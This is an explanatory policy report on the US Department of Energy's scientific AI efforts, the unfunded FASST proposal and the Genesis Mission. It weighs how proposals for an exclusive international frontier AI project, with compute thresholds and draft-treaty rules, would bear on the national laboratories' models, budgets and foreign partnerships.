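# National scientific AI programs and an international frontier AI project

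## National laboratories, scientific AI and the idea of a joint frontier project

Scientific AI is artificial intelligence that researchers build or adapt for work in fields such as physics, materials, biology, fusion or climate. Governments run programs to build it. The largest is the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, and China and Europe have counterparts. Some researchers have proposed that states build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI, together in a single international project, and some of them would forbid anyone to build it elsewhere. These plans raise the question of what would happen to the AI that national laboratories build for science if states agreed to build frontier AI only through a joint project.

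Some scientific AI would be unaffected, because a program that predicts the shape of a protein has little in common with a chatbot. The rest has more in common with chatbots and could be affected. Knowing what the laboratories do and how their models work helps to tell the two kinds apart.

### What a national laboratory is

A national laboratory is a research institution that a state owns or funds to serve its scientific, energy or defense missions. The US Department of Energy has 17 of them. According to the department, they grew out of the government's enormous spending on research during the Second World War. Contractors run all of them except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government operates itself. For example, the University of Chicago operates Argonne in Illinois, and Stanford University operates SLAC in California. The department keeps control through money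 and performance reviews. Its Office of Science, which oversees ten of the laboratories, grades their contractors every year and uses the grades to set their fees.

The laboratories do very different work. Three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The department's *Office of Science Laboratories* gives their histories. Los Alamos, which began in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, still develops nuclear weapons. Sandia keeps the existing stockpile safe and reliable, and has 10,600 employees according to the National Laboratories' *Our Labs*. Livermore, which dates from 1952, is the country's other weapons design laboratory. Other laboratories work on subjects far from weapons, such as elementary particles at Fermilab, the atomic nucleus at Jefferson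 Lab and fusion at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Scientists from universities and companies come to the laboratories to use machines that their own institutions could not afford.

Some institutions also do both weapons work and open science. Los Alamos researches renewable energy, materials and biology as well as weapons, and a model of how metals behave under extreme pressure could interest both planetary scientists and bomb designers. US law puts nuclear weapons information in a separate category, Restricted Data, which officials may share only under special authority. So even a government that wanted to give all its scientific AI to an international body could not simply hand over everything its laboratories have.

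A broader reason to expect reluctance is that the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories* says one purpose of the laboratories is to sustain capabilities "to which the government requires assured access". A capability held by an international body and subject to other states' votes is not assured in that sense. The department was writing about laboratories in general, not AI, so this is only a clue to how officials think.

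### Domain-specific models and frontier models

A domain-specific model is trained mainly on data from one field, for tasks in that field. The standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It was trained mainly on structures that biologists had already worked out by experiment. It can't summarize a paper, write a computer program or plan an experiment.

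A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Examples include the American company OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT. Developers train these models on large amounts of text and computer code from many fields, and the same model can draft a contract, debug a program or explain a result in chemistry.

A scientific foundation model falls between the two. It is a large model that learns from scientific data and that researchers can adapt to many tasks within one or several sciences. In October 2026 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the French AI company Mistral announced plans for one called Flare. It would work on the same principle as the large language models behind chatbots but learn from billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build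 Flare*. It would replace several specialized programs that now reconstruct and identify particles. The partners have signed only a statement of intent, with no budget or timetable, so Flare shows a direction for research but has no results yet. Even so, the plan suggests that scientific AI is hard to separate from general AI by its underlying technology, since the two differ mainly in their data and purpose.

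The distinction between frontier AI and scientific AI blurs further when a laboratory connects a general-purpose frontier model to its own resources, because the combined system is scientific AI built on a frontier model. Suppose a researcher wants an alloy that survives inside a fusion reactor. Without first being trained specifically on metallurgy, the model can read the laboratory's past measurements and suggest candidates. It can then write the input for a simulation code (a program that calculates how a physical system behaves), run the code, compare the outputs and send the best candidates to an automated instrument for testing.

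The Genesis Mission has roughly this aim. The Department of Energy says one of the mission's teams turns AI models into "active collaborators" that develop hypotheses, run simulations and execute experiments. OpenAI, Google and xAI are among the mission's partner companies. The department has also released Genesis Agent Skills, free software that supplies the laboratories' specialist knowledge to AI coding tools, according to Black Engineer's *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*.

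### The joint frontier project and the line around it

A joint frontier project is a proposed body that several states would own or govern together and that would develop frontier models for all its members. Some proposals add exclusivity, a rule that nobody else may train such models. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give the plainest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most human work). Their consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would outlaw all other training runs above a set size. They argue that an AI system can gain abilities quickly during training, so inspecting the finished model comes too late. A ban that applies before training needs a limit that inspectors can check in advance. A model's abilities don't exist yet at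 that point, so the ban uses a compute threshold, a limit on the total computation used in training. Large training runs need many specialized chips, which are physical objects in buildings, and cloud-computing companies already track how much of this capacity each customer uses. A compute threshold can apply to any model design, and more computation has generally meant more ability.

Proposals for an international frontier AI project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it, according to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. There are exceptions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized countries pool chips, researchers and data to compete with American and Chinese developers, which presupposes that those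 developers continue their work. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the frontier training runs.

Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses 10²⁷, a thousand times more.

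An exascale computer performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Alice Recoque, a public supercomputer that France planned for 2026, is in this class. Such a machine would need about 12 days of uninterrupted work to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and nearly 32 years to perform 10²⁷. These figures are rough, because exascale ratings assume high-precision numbers and the same machine runs several times faster on the lower-precision numbers used in AI training, but the thousandfold gap between the two limits remains. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would cover a model that a national laboratory could train on its own machine in two weeks, whereas a ban at 10²⁷ would hardly affect the laboratory.

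A compute threshold treats a model of particle collisions and a chatbot the same way if they were trained with equal compute, even though Hausenloy and colleagues say they want narrow AI to flourish outside their consortium. They also concede that better algorithms will make models more capable for the same amount of compute, so they propose lowering the threshold over time. A threshold that falls to keep up with general-purpose models will eventually cover large scientific models too.

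How the rules define training matters just as much. Article II of the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, counts fine-tuning, or further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use, as a training run. A laboratory that fine-tuned a general-purpose model on its fusion data would therefore come under the rules if the run were large enough. A laboratory that only let the same model read the data and operate the simulation codes would not change the model, so it would not be conducting a training run. It could comply fully with a compute threshold and still depend for its research on the joint project, which under exclusivity would be the only source of new frontier models.

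Some drafts deal with hard cases through exemptions, which let named programs or kinds of AI continue outside the joint project or above the general limit. *Article IV* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty, which aims to stop the development of superhuman AI rather than pool it, would let an international agency's council approve exemptions by a two-thirds vote. The article gives self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. It doesn't list science in general, so a fusion or climate model would have to qualify as one of the other activities that the agency's director-general considers safe.

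Hausenloy and colleagues expect their proposed consortium to begin with narrow systems for scientific problems, and mention extending what AlphaFold can do. Under that plan, the joint project and the national laboratories would work on the same things from the start.

### What there is to go on

No joint frontier project exists. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It is planned as a non-profit research laboratory using public computing power and private money. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as its start date and describes its task as work on frontier models. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*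 also lists models of the physical world, simulation and tools to speed up research among its aims.

EFAI lacks the monopoly that Hausenloy and colleagues have in mind. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents the laboratory as an addition to Europe's existing companies and startups, and calls for governments to keep supporting them. EFAI is also small. Its founders expect to start with resources worth more than €1 billion, part of them in kind, and the participating countries plan to contribute 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, less than half the number in Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany. By comparison, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a single leading training run in 2027 will cost $2.8 billion.

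The evidence on the main question therefore has to come from governments' existing programs and from earlier international projects. The existing programs show what governments pay for, whom they admit and whose models they use. The earlier projects show what states shared and what they held back, though proposals differ on which precedent fits. Hausenloy and colleagues point to CERN and to ITER, the fusion reactor in France; Abecassis and colleagues point to CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus; and Forethought points to Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites.

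The proposals show what the researchers who wrote them would permit outside a joint project, but they are weaker evidence of what governments would accept. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible, and Forethought warns that the specifics of its draft treaty are almost certainly off. Governments' conduct is stronger evidence because it costs them money, but no government has yet faced a treaty that would require it to give up its own program.

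## FASST: the US proposal of 2024

In May 2024, under President Biden, the Department of Energy announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a predecessor of the Genesis Mission. Its laboratories would build large AI models for science, energy and national security. Congress considered a bill to authorize the program, but the bill lapsed, and FASST never got a budget. It is still useful evidence because its supporters had to explain why the government needed its own advanced AI when American companies already led the world.

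### The laboratories' 2023 report

The idea came from the laboratories. Well over a thousand researchers took part in workshops in 2019 and 2022, and the laboratories set out their conclusions in Argonne National Laboratory's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023). After the 2019 workshops they had expected AI to spread from project to project, but by 2023 they thought this was too slow. Language models had gained new abilities as they grew, and one large model could serve many tasks, whereas each laboratory team usually wrote its own program for its own problem. The laboratories proposed several campaigns, each with hundreds of people who would assemble data from across the department and train large models on it.

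Many of these would be surrogate models, which learn from a simulation's results to imitate it with far less computation. The laboratories wanted them because the computing power a simulation needs rises steeply with its detail. Making a three-dimensional simulation ten times finer takes a computer 10,000 times as powerful, since it needs ten times as many points in each direction and ten times as many time steps. One surrogate for a fusion code already ran more than 5,000 times faster than the original. The laboratories also wanted language models for nuclear weapons staff, who can spend months searching design and test documents after a component fails.

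The laboratories illustrated the scale they had in mind with OpenAI's GPT-4, which they said had taken months to train on an exascale machine. An exascale machine running at its rated speed for 90 days performs about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is eight times the limit Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in the same year, and less than a hundredth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty.

The laboratories thought they had the hardware for this. They expected two of the department's supercomputers, Frontier and Aurora, to offer nearly five times the capacity of OpenAI's system by late 2023. They worried more about keeping AI specialists, who were leaving for companies.

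### Announcement, roadmap and request for comments

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI conference in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. The Department of Energy announced a roadmap on 16 July, and Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said in its *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the initiative would "provide a national capability in AI".

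In September the Department of Energy asked universities, companies and the public how it should carry out the plan, with answers due by 11 November, six days after the presidential election. The department still called FASST a "proposed" initiative and warned that the answers would not commit it to anything.

### The four pillars

The department divided FASST into data, computing, models and applications.

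**Data.** The department runs 34 user facilities, such as particle accelerators and powerful X-ray sources, which produce measurements in many formats. FASST would have collected these measurements and converted them into a form that a model can learn from ("AI-ready", in the department's term). The department's request for comments asked which data it should tokenize (cut into the small units that a model reads) first. Companies and outside scientists would have had access to some of the datasets. The plan also covered classified data, including the weapons laboratories' records.

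The department planned a new generation of energy-efficient supercomputers for AI and testbeds for new chips and software. The Senate bill to establish FASST called for both classified and unclassified machines in facilities the department owned, and for checks on suppliers. The department also asked how it could work with cloud companies.

**Models.** Rick Stevens, an associate director of Argonne, gave the most detailed description of the models. In *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, Stevens (2024) proposed that the laboratories train one group of foundation models for open science and another for national security. The training data would combine scientific datasets with computer code and general text, including news, law and history. He also described eleven models for particular areas, such as materials, particle physics, biology and the electric grid, which researchers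 could fine-tune further. One of the eleven would read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses, talk to researchers and manage the other models.

Helena Fu, who directed the department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that FASST would not necessarily produce the kind of model that recommends travel destinations or helps people write essays. But a model that is trained on general text and code, talks to people and directs other models is close to a frontier model.

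The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), came closer still. It counted any model with more than a trillion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training) as frontier AI, and described the department's data as "a unique asset to rapidly develop frontier AI models". It gave the secretary of energy three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models, which it defined as only those that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill therefore directed the laboratories to build models that supporters of exclusivity would want to keep out of national control.

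**Applications.** Researchers would have adapted the models for particular problems, such as making the grid more efficient or modernizing the nuclear stockpile. As an early example of what AI could do, the department pointed to a battery material using 70% less lithium, which it had developed with Microsoft. The bill would have created at least eight AI research centers in the laboratories, each with a research goal to reach within seven years.

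### What Congress did with the money

Federal programs usually need both an authorization from Congress, which creates the program and may set how much can be spent on it, and an appropriation, which provides the money. The bill to authorize FASST was the Department of Energy AI Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced on 10 July 2024. It proposed authorizing $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. The annual amount was more than five times the $455 million that the president had requested in his budget, according to Axios.

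The Senate energy committee removed this money in the version it reported on 21 November, which replaced the bill's entire text. The new text kept the program, the eight centers and a requirement to hire and train at least 500 researchers, but authorized no sum for them. The only remaining funding authorization was an unspecified amount for reviewing foreign visitors to the laboratories. Summaries of the bill often miss this change. The entry *Department of Energy AI Act* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still gives the $2.4 billion figure, though it marks the bill as defunct.

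FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* shows that the Senate placed the bill on its calendar the day the committee reported it, and lists no votes. A House committee had approved a similar bill by voice vote in September, and Congress Docket's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists no action after that. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

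Congress could still have provided money through the department's ordinary budget. According to the Computing Research Association (CRA, 2024), the program that pays for the Office of Science's supercomputers and computing research received $1.02 billion in 2024. For 2025, the president and the Senate committee proposed $1.15 billion, and the House proposed $1.11 billion. These increases were for the whole program, not only for AI. The Senate committee's list of initiatives that cut across the department, in *Senate Report 118-205*, does not include FASST. The only sum for AI on that list is up to $20 million for managing the electric grid.

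Congress never passed those spending bills. In March 2025 it instead funded most programs for the rest of the fiscal year at close to their 2024 levels, which it had set before the department announced FASST. FASST therefore almost certainly never had its own budget line. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood had already described it as "not funded" in November 2024. Stevens mentioned several early efforts in the laboratories to build foundation models for science, so some of the work went ahead anyway.

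### Why the government should have its own AI

Stevens, who supported FASST, called the United States the clear leader in commercial AI. But he thought the government had fallen behind its own companies by investing too little in frontier AI for purposes that were neither commercial nor military. He also thought it had focused on reducing AI's risks when it should have been using AI to gain an advantage. Rival states made this more urgent, and he named China and Russia as adversaries. Manchin, quoted by Utility Dive, said the country had to act "before our adversaries do" and argued that using the existing laboratories would save time and money.

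The department's main argument was that companies would not do this work themselves. Fu said FASST would take on problems that the private sector would not or could not invest in. Argonne National Laboratory had noted in 2023 that industry's goals only partly matched the department's and that its data were often very different. This is a good reason for the government to pay for models of fusion plasmas or aging warheads, but not necessarily to build them itself, since it could hire a company.

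Stevens's argument about regulation is a better reason for the government to build AI itself. He said that a government regulating AI needs experts who are independent of the companies it regulates, and that the department could provide them. People gain much of that expertise by training large models. Secrecy is another reason for government control, but it doesn't require building models from scratch, because a laboratory could run a company's model on its own secure computers and fine-tune it there on classified data.

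Both arguments would also count against relying on a joint frontier project, since the government would share control of it with other states.

Critics mostly objected to how the department planned to carry out FASST. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, thought it was arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative but far too small. He told Axios that it would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. The original bill's $12 billion would have partly met this criticism, but the committee removed it. Staffing was a similar problem. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, quoted Stevens as saying that FASST would need about 2,000 more staff, four times the bill's minimum.

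Kaushik also warned that if the department kept all the classified models, adversaries would have "a single point of attack" from which to steal secrets. The committee's revised bill added security requirements and included the theft or corruption of data among the risks the department had to study. But it kept the program centralized, so the risk Kaushik described would have remained.

Lockwood thought the work on AI governance was the most compelling part of the plan, but he complained that the plan was vague and wrote "whatever that means" beside the term "AI-ready". The department requested comments partly to fill in such details. It also asked how it should weigh the benefits of publishing its models against the risks to national security, but FASST ended before it had to decide.

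### Foreign partners

The department said little about other countries. Its roadmap announcement mentioned academic and industry partners, and its request for comments listed many kinds of organizations but no foreign governments. Yet President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had, in Stevens's summary, directed the department to expand its work with international partners on foundation models. The Senate bill allowed partnerships on frontier AI with international organizations "aligned with the interests of the United States".

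The laboratories' 2023 report described other countries, including allies, mainly as competitors. It warned that without the department's leadership and investment, the most powerful supercomputers would be in China, Japan and the European Union.

The committee's revised bill was also more cautious about foreign researchers. According to its findings, the laboratories had given about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia. The bill would have required counterintelligence officials to assess visitors from countries that US intelligence considered a direct threat, but the laboratories could still have admitted people against their advice. The findings also described international scientific cooperation as critical to keeping the country's technological lead.

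None of these documents considered building AI in an institution that several states would own.

### What carried over

The Trump administration replaced FASST with the Genesis Mission, which kept the basic idea of using AI to speed up research across science, energy and nuclear security, as well as the Department of Energy's role in organizing the work. In *The Genesis Mission*, a call for funding applications, the department asked for interdisciplinary teams to develop new AI models for a set of national challenges.

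The bill's eight centers, hiring requirement and program for evaluating the risks of AI never took effect. The department's energy priorities also changed. The FASST roadmap had promised affordable clean energy technologies, and Stevens's eleven models included one for clean energy and another for capturing and storing carbon dioxide. The offices behind the Genesis call include one for critical minerals and another for hydrocarbons and geothermal energy.

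## The Genesis Mission: the order, the platform and the money

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, pointed out that it can give agencies tasks and deadlines but can't provide new money or legal authority. Supporters of FASST had sought a law and a budget first and got neither. Trump instead told the Department of Energy to start with the money Congress had already given it.

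Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of IBM's research division, runs the mission. Its stated goal is to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade. The order doesn't mention that goal, which officials added later.

### What the order requires

In the opening section of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump says the United States is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He compares the mission to the Manhattan Project and gives "America's technological dominance and global strategic leadership" as its ultimate aim. He doesn't list sharing the results with other countries among its purposes.

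Trump and Franklin Roosevelt justified science differently, according to Patrick McCray, a historian interviewed in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026). McCray compared Trump's letter to his science adviser with the letters Roosevelt wrote at the end of the Second World War. He found little in Trump's about fighting disease or lengthening lives, and much more about getting ahead. A government loses little by sharing results with other countries if its aim is to cure diseases, but it loses more if its aim is to win a race. The opening section of an order binds nobody, so the sections that assign duties are better evidence of the government's aims.

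Section 3(a) instructs the secretary of energy to build and run the American Science and Security Platform, which has six components:

- computing power from the laboratories' supercomputers and from secure cloud services
- AI frameworks, including agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps) to explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work
- computational tools such as predictive models and simulations
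- domain-specific foundation models for each of the sciences involved
- secure access to datasets, including companies' data and data that the department's simulations generate
- tools for experiments and manufacturing that run by themselves or with help from AI

The order never mentions frontier models, although the Senate bill for FASST had called for frontier AI by name. Trump asked only for models of particular sciences. On paper, the United States could keep everything on this list and still leave frontier models to a joint project. But the agents need a capable general-purpose model, and section 5(c) directs the secretary to work with outside partners that have "advanced AI".

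The order also sets a series of deadlines.

| Days after the order | Date | What the secretary had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | Submit a list of at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available to the mission |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | Identify a first set of data and models, and plan how to add other institutions' datasets securely |
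| 240 | 22 July 2026 | Review the robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct |
| 270 | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" of the platform for at least one challenge |

The 270-day deadline matters most because it's the only one that calls for a working product. But the secretary only had to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, and only if Congress had provided enough money.

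Section 5(c) covers outside partners, such as companies and universities. The secretary must draw up standard agreements for sharing data and models, decide who owns inventions, and set "uniform and stringent" rules for access to data. Partners must comply with classification and export controls. The department must also apply "the highest standards" when vetting everyone who wants to use the platform.

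These rules would burden a foreign partner more than an American one. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as exporting it, even inside an American laboratory. Congress may also bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public areas of the department's laboratories. The House of Representatives passed a defense bill with this provision in July 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), but the Senate had not yet acted on it.

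Section 5(d), a single sentence, is the only part of the order about working with other countries. Under it, the president's science adviser "shall, to the extent appropriate, identify opportunities for international scientific collaboration" that support the mission. The adviser must identify opportunities but doesn't have to pursue them, and decides how much is appropriate, so an adviser who found no suitable opportunities would still have complied fully. The task has no deadline, although most of the secretary's tasks do, and international collaboration isn't among the six subjects the order lists for the secretary's annual report.

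Section 5(d) does not forbid cooperation either, and Japan has since joined the mission as a partner. But the order lets other countries help with an American program and makes no provision for governing a program jointly.

### How the platform is meant to work

One project the department chose in October 2026 is a good example of what the platform is for. Researchers led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign want a better way to extract rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, from American sources. Rare earths are hard to separate because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. One method uses ligands, molecules that attach to a metal. Some ligands bind metals more or less strongly when they gain or lose electrons, so a voltage can make them pick up a metal and later release it.

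Under the order's design, a chemist looking for such a ligand would first sign in to the platform and choose an AI model. Working as an agent, the model would read published papers and the laboratories' past measurements. It would then propose a hypothesis about which kinds of ligand might hold one rare earth more tightly than the others. These could include many thousands of molecules, so a domain-specific model trained on chemical data would estimate how well each one binds and discard most of them.

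The agent would then simulate the remaining candidates by writing the input for a quantum chemistry code, which calculates how electrons arrange themselves around the metal, and running the code on a supercomputer. These calculations take far longer than the domain-specific model's estimates but are usually more accurate, so they catch many of its mistakes.

The best few candidates would go to a robotic laboratory. Robots would mix each ligand with a solution of several metals, apply a voltage and measure how much of each metal the ligand picked up. The agent would compare the measurements with the predictions and choose the next experiment.

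The results would then go back into the platform's data, with a record of how the laboratory obtained them. Failed experiments are valuable because scientists rarely publish them, and a model trained only on successes tends to make overly optimistic predictions. The domain-specific model would train on the larger dataset, so the next search would start from better estimates.

Gil has also described using the laboratories' simulations to train AI models that predict outcomes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Simulated data are cheaper to produce than experimental data, but a model trained on them also learns the simulation's errors. Without the robotic experiments to correct those errors, the system could get better at reproducing them.

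In the same talk Gil predicted that research would become a hundred times faster. The official goal of doubling productivity is much more modest and probably more realistic. Some steps may well become a hundred times faster, but the whole process can't go faster than its slowest step, and the chemical reactions still take just as long.

Under a joint frontier project with exclusivity, the laboratories would keep nearly all of this process but would need the project for new versions of the general-purpose model behind the agent. The platform's security also depends on such models. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* reports Gil saying that the department would use the most powerful AI both to attack its own systems and to defend them. A government that had to ask an international body for the strongest models would therefore also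 depend on that body to protect its laboratories' data.

Gil told a House committee in December 2025 that Genesis would use several domain-specific models rather than one general model. He gave security as the reason, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Question Feasibility, Costs of Trump’s Genesis AI Mission*. A model can reveal what it learned in training, so the department would treat each model like the data behind it. It might share models trained on public data, but would not let private companies take models trained on classified information. Keeping the models separate stops one partner's secrets from reaching another.

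By June 2026 he was also naming frontier models tailored to science among the results by which people should judge the mission (Nextgov, *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since the department could have both kinds, but the later one goes beyond the order. Because a frontier model tailored to science is still a frontier model, the second statement also makes the mission harder to exempt from a treaty.

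### The challenges and the awards

The department announced 26 challenges in February 2026, more than the minimum of 20. They are broad goals that many teams can work on. FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams* gives three examples: an AI platform for fusion, better ways to manage the energy used by data centers, and digital twins to make biotechnology less risky to develop. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular machine or system that engineers update with measurements from the real one.

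The list grew to 33 in July, when other federal agencies joined, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes some of the work. The Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration will use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of components for conventional and nuclear weapons. The Department of Veterans Affairs will use the Department of Energy's supercomputers to train models on veterans' health records and genetic data, with the aim of detecting disease earlier. Those records are private, so an international body would have as much trouble getting them as getting weapons data.

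The department had started paying for the platform before it chose the challenges. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Part of the money was for the American Science Cloud, the computing environment that will bring the laboratories' data, models and supercomputers together. Another part was for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, which will build scientific models. Argonne received $30 million for ModCon. In mid-2026 the American Science Cloud was still "to-be-built", according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress.

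In March 2026 the department invited teams to apply for $293 million to work on the challenges. Small teams could get between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months, and large teams could get larger awards for three years. The department received over 5,000 submissions, according to Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*. Gil told Axios, in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), that this was about two and a half times the department's previous record.

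On 22 July the department selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project is due to receive $60 million over three years to make nuclear facilities faster to build, safer and cheaper to run. Selection didn't guarantee funding, because the department still had to negotiate each award and could cancel.

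Most of the projects are small. The department had allocated about $250 million by then, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Excluding the nuclear project, the average is less than $700,000 per project. The teams also get time on the department's computers, but a grant of that size pays a few people to test an idea for nine months and wouldn't pay for a large new model.

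The Department of Energy announced the larger awards on 8 October, with $159 million for 12 projects, or about $13 million each on average. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes several of them. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a digital twin of SPARC, its fusion demonstration device. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology will use AI to speed up calculations of the interactions between quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can be trained on it.

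Six small projects won awards on the same day, bringing the first year's total to 297. The department will spend $434 million on the 297 projects, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*. It also plans a fellowship for 100 doctoral students in 2027, with an initial $20 million, and wants them to finish in four years instead of the usual six or seven.

The department also changed its vocabulary in the October announcement. In July it had written about AI, but now it used "Super Intelligence", or SI, for projects of the same kind. For example, it wrote that the RNA database will train "SI models" and that Fermilab will use SI to design chips. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system that is much better than people at almost every intellectual task. A model of RNA structures or a digital twin of a fusion device is far narrower than that.

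The new name could still cause trouble in a negotiation. Several proposals for international control aim to stop superintelligence or restrict it to one project. If a treaty used the word without defining it precisely, the Department of Energy would already have a national program that claims to be building what the treaty restricts. Defining the treaty's terms by compute or ability would avoid the confusion, but American officials would still have to explain at home why they had agreed to restrict something they had linked to fusion power and hardier crops in their own press releases.

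### What the $5 billion counts

The White House announced on 22 July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. Headlines usually give this figure, but it isn't a budget. According to *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, funding calls, datasets and research facilities. Some of these contributions are money for new work, and others are resources the agencies already have.

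The largest share named by any agency comes from the Defense Department, which expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, promised more than $400 million for 20 test beds and another $100 million for datasets. The head of NASA estimated that his agency would contribute more than $100 million over the next few years. Together these come to about $2.1 billion, less than half of the total. In its own announcement, NASA gave no sum but offered more than 150 petabytes of data from decades of missions (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

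Much of the $5 billion also depended on decisions that Congress hadn't made when the White House announced it. The Defense Department's $1.3 billion belongs to the 2027 fiscal year, and lawmakers hadn't agreed on a budget for that year. On the same day as the announcement, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If the total is shrinking while Genesis grows, part of the $5 billion is probably money the agencies would have spent on other research.

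At the July summit, Gil announced that members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies, universities and others take part, had promised over $800 million in resources. AIP noted that this might include contributions in kind. Google's share was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. By November the total had reached $2.5 billion and the consortium had grown from about 40 members to about 70, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Credits and tokens give the mission access to AI but not ownership of it, and their value depends on prices the companies set.

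The Department of Energy's own awards are a firmer measure. It awarded $320 million in December 2025 and $434 million for the challenge projects, a total of $754 million, some of it spread over three years. That is less than a third of what FASST's supporters wanted per year, and just over a quarter of what Abecassis and colleagues expect one leading training run to cost in 2027. So the United States is funding a large scientific AI program, but not with enough money for the department to train frontier models without companies.

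Gil has asked for more money. For fiscal year 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's new office for AI and quantum computing, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill proposed up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Meanwhile, the department was operating at 2026 spending levels under a stopgap law that ran until 11 December.

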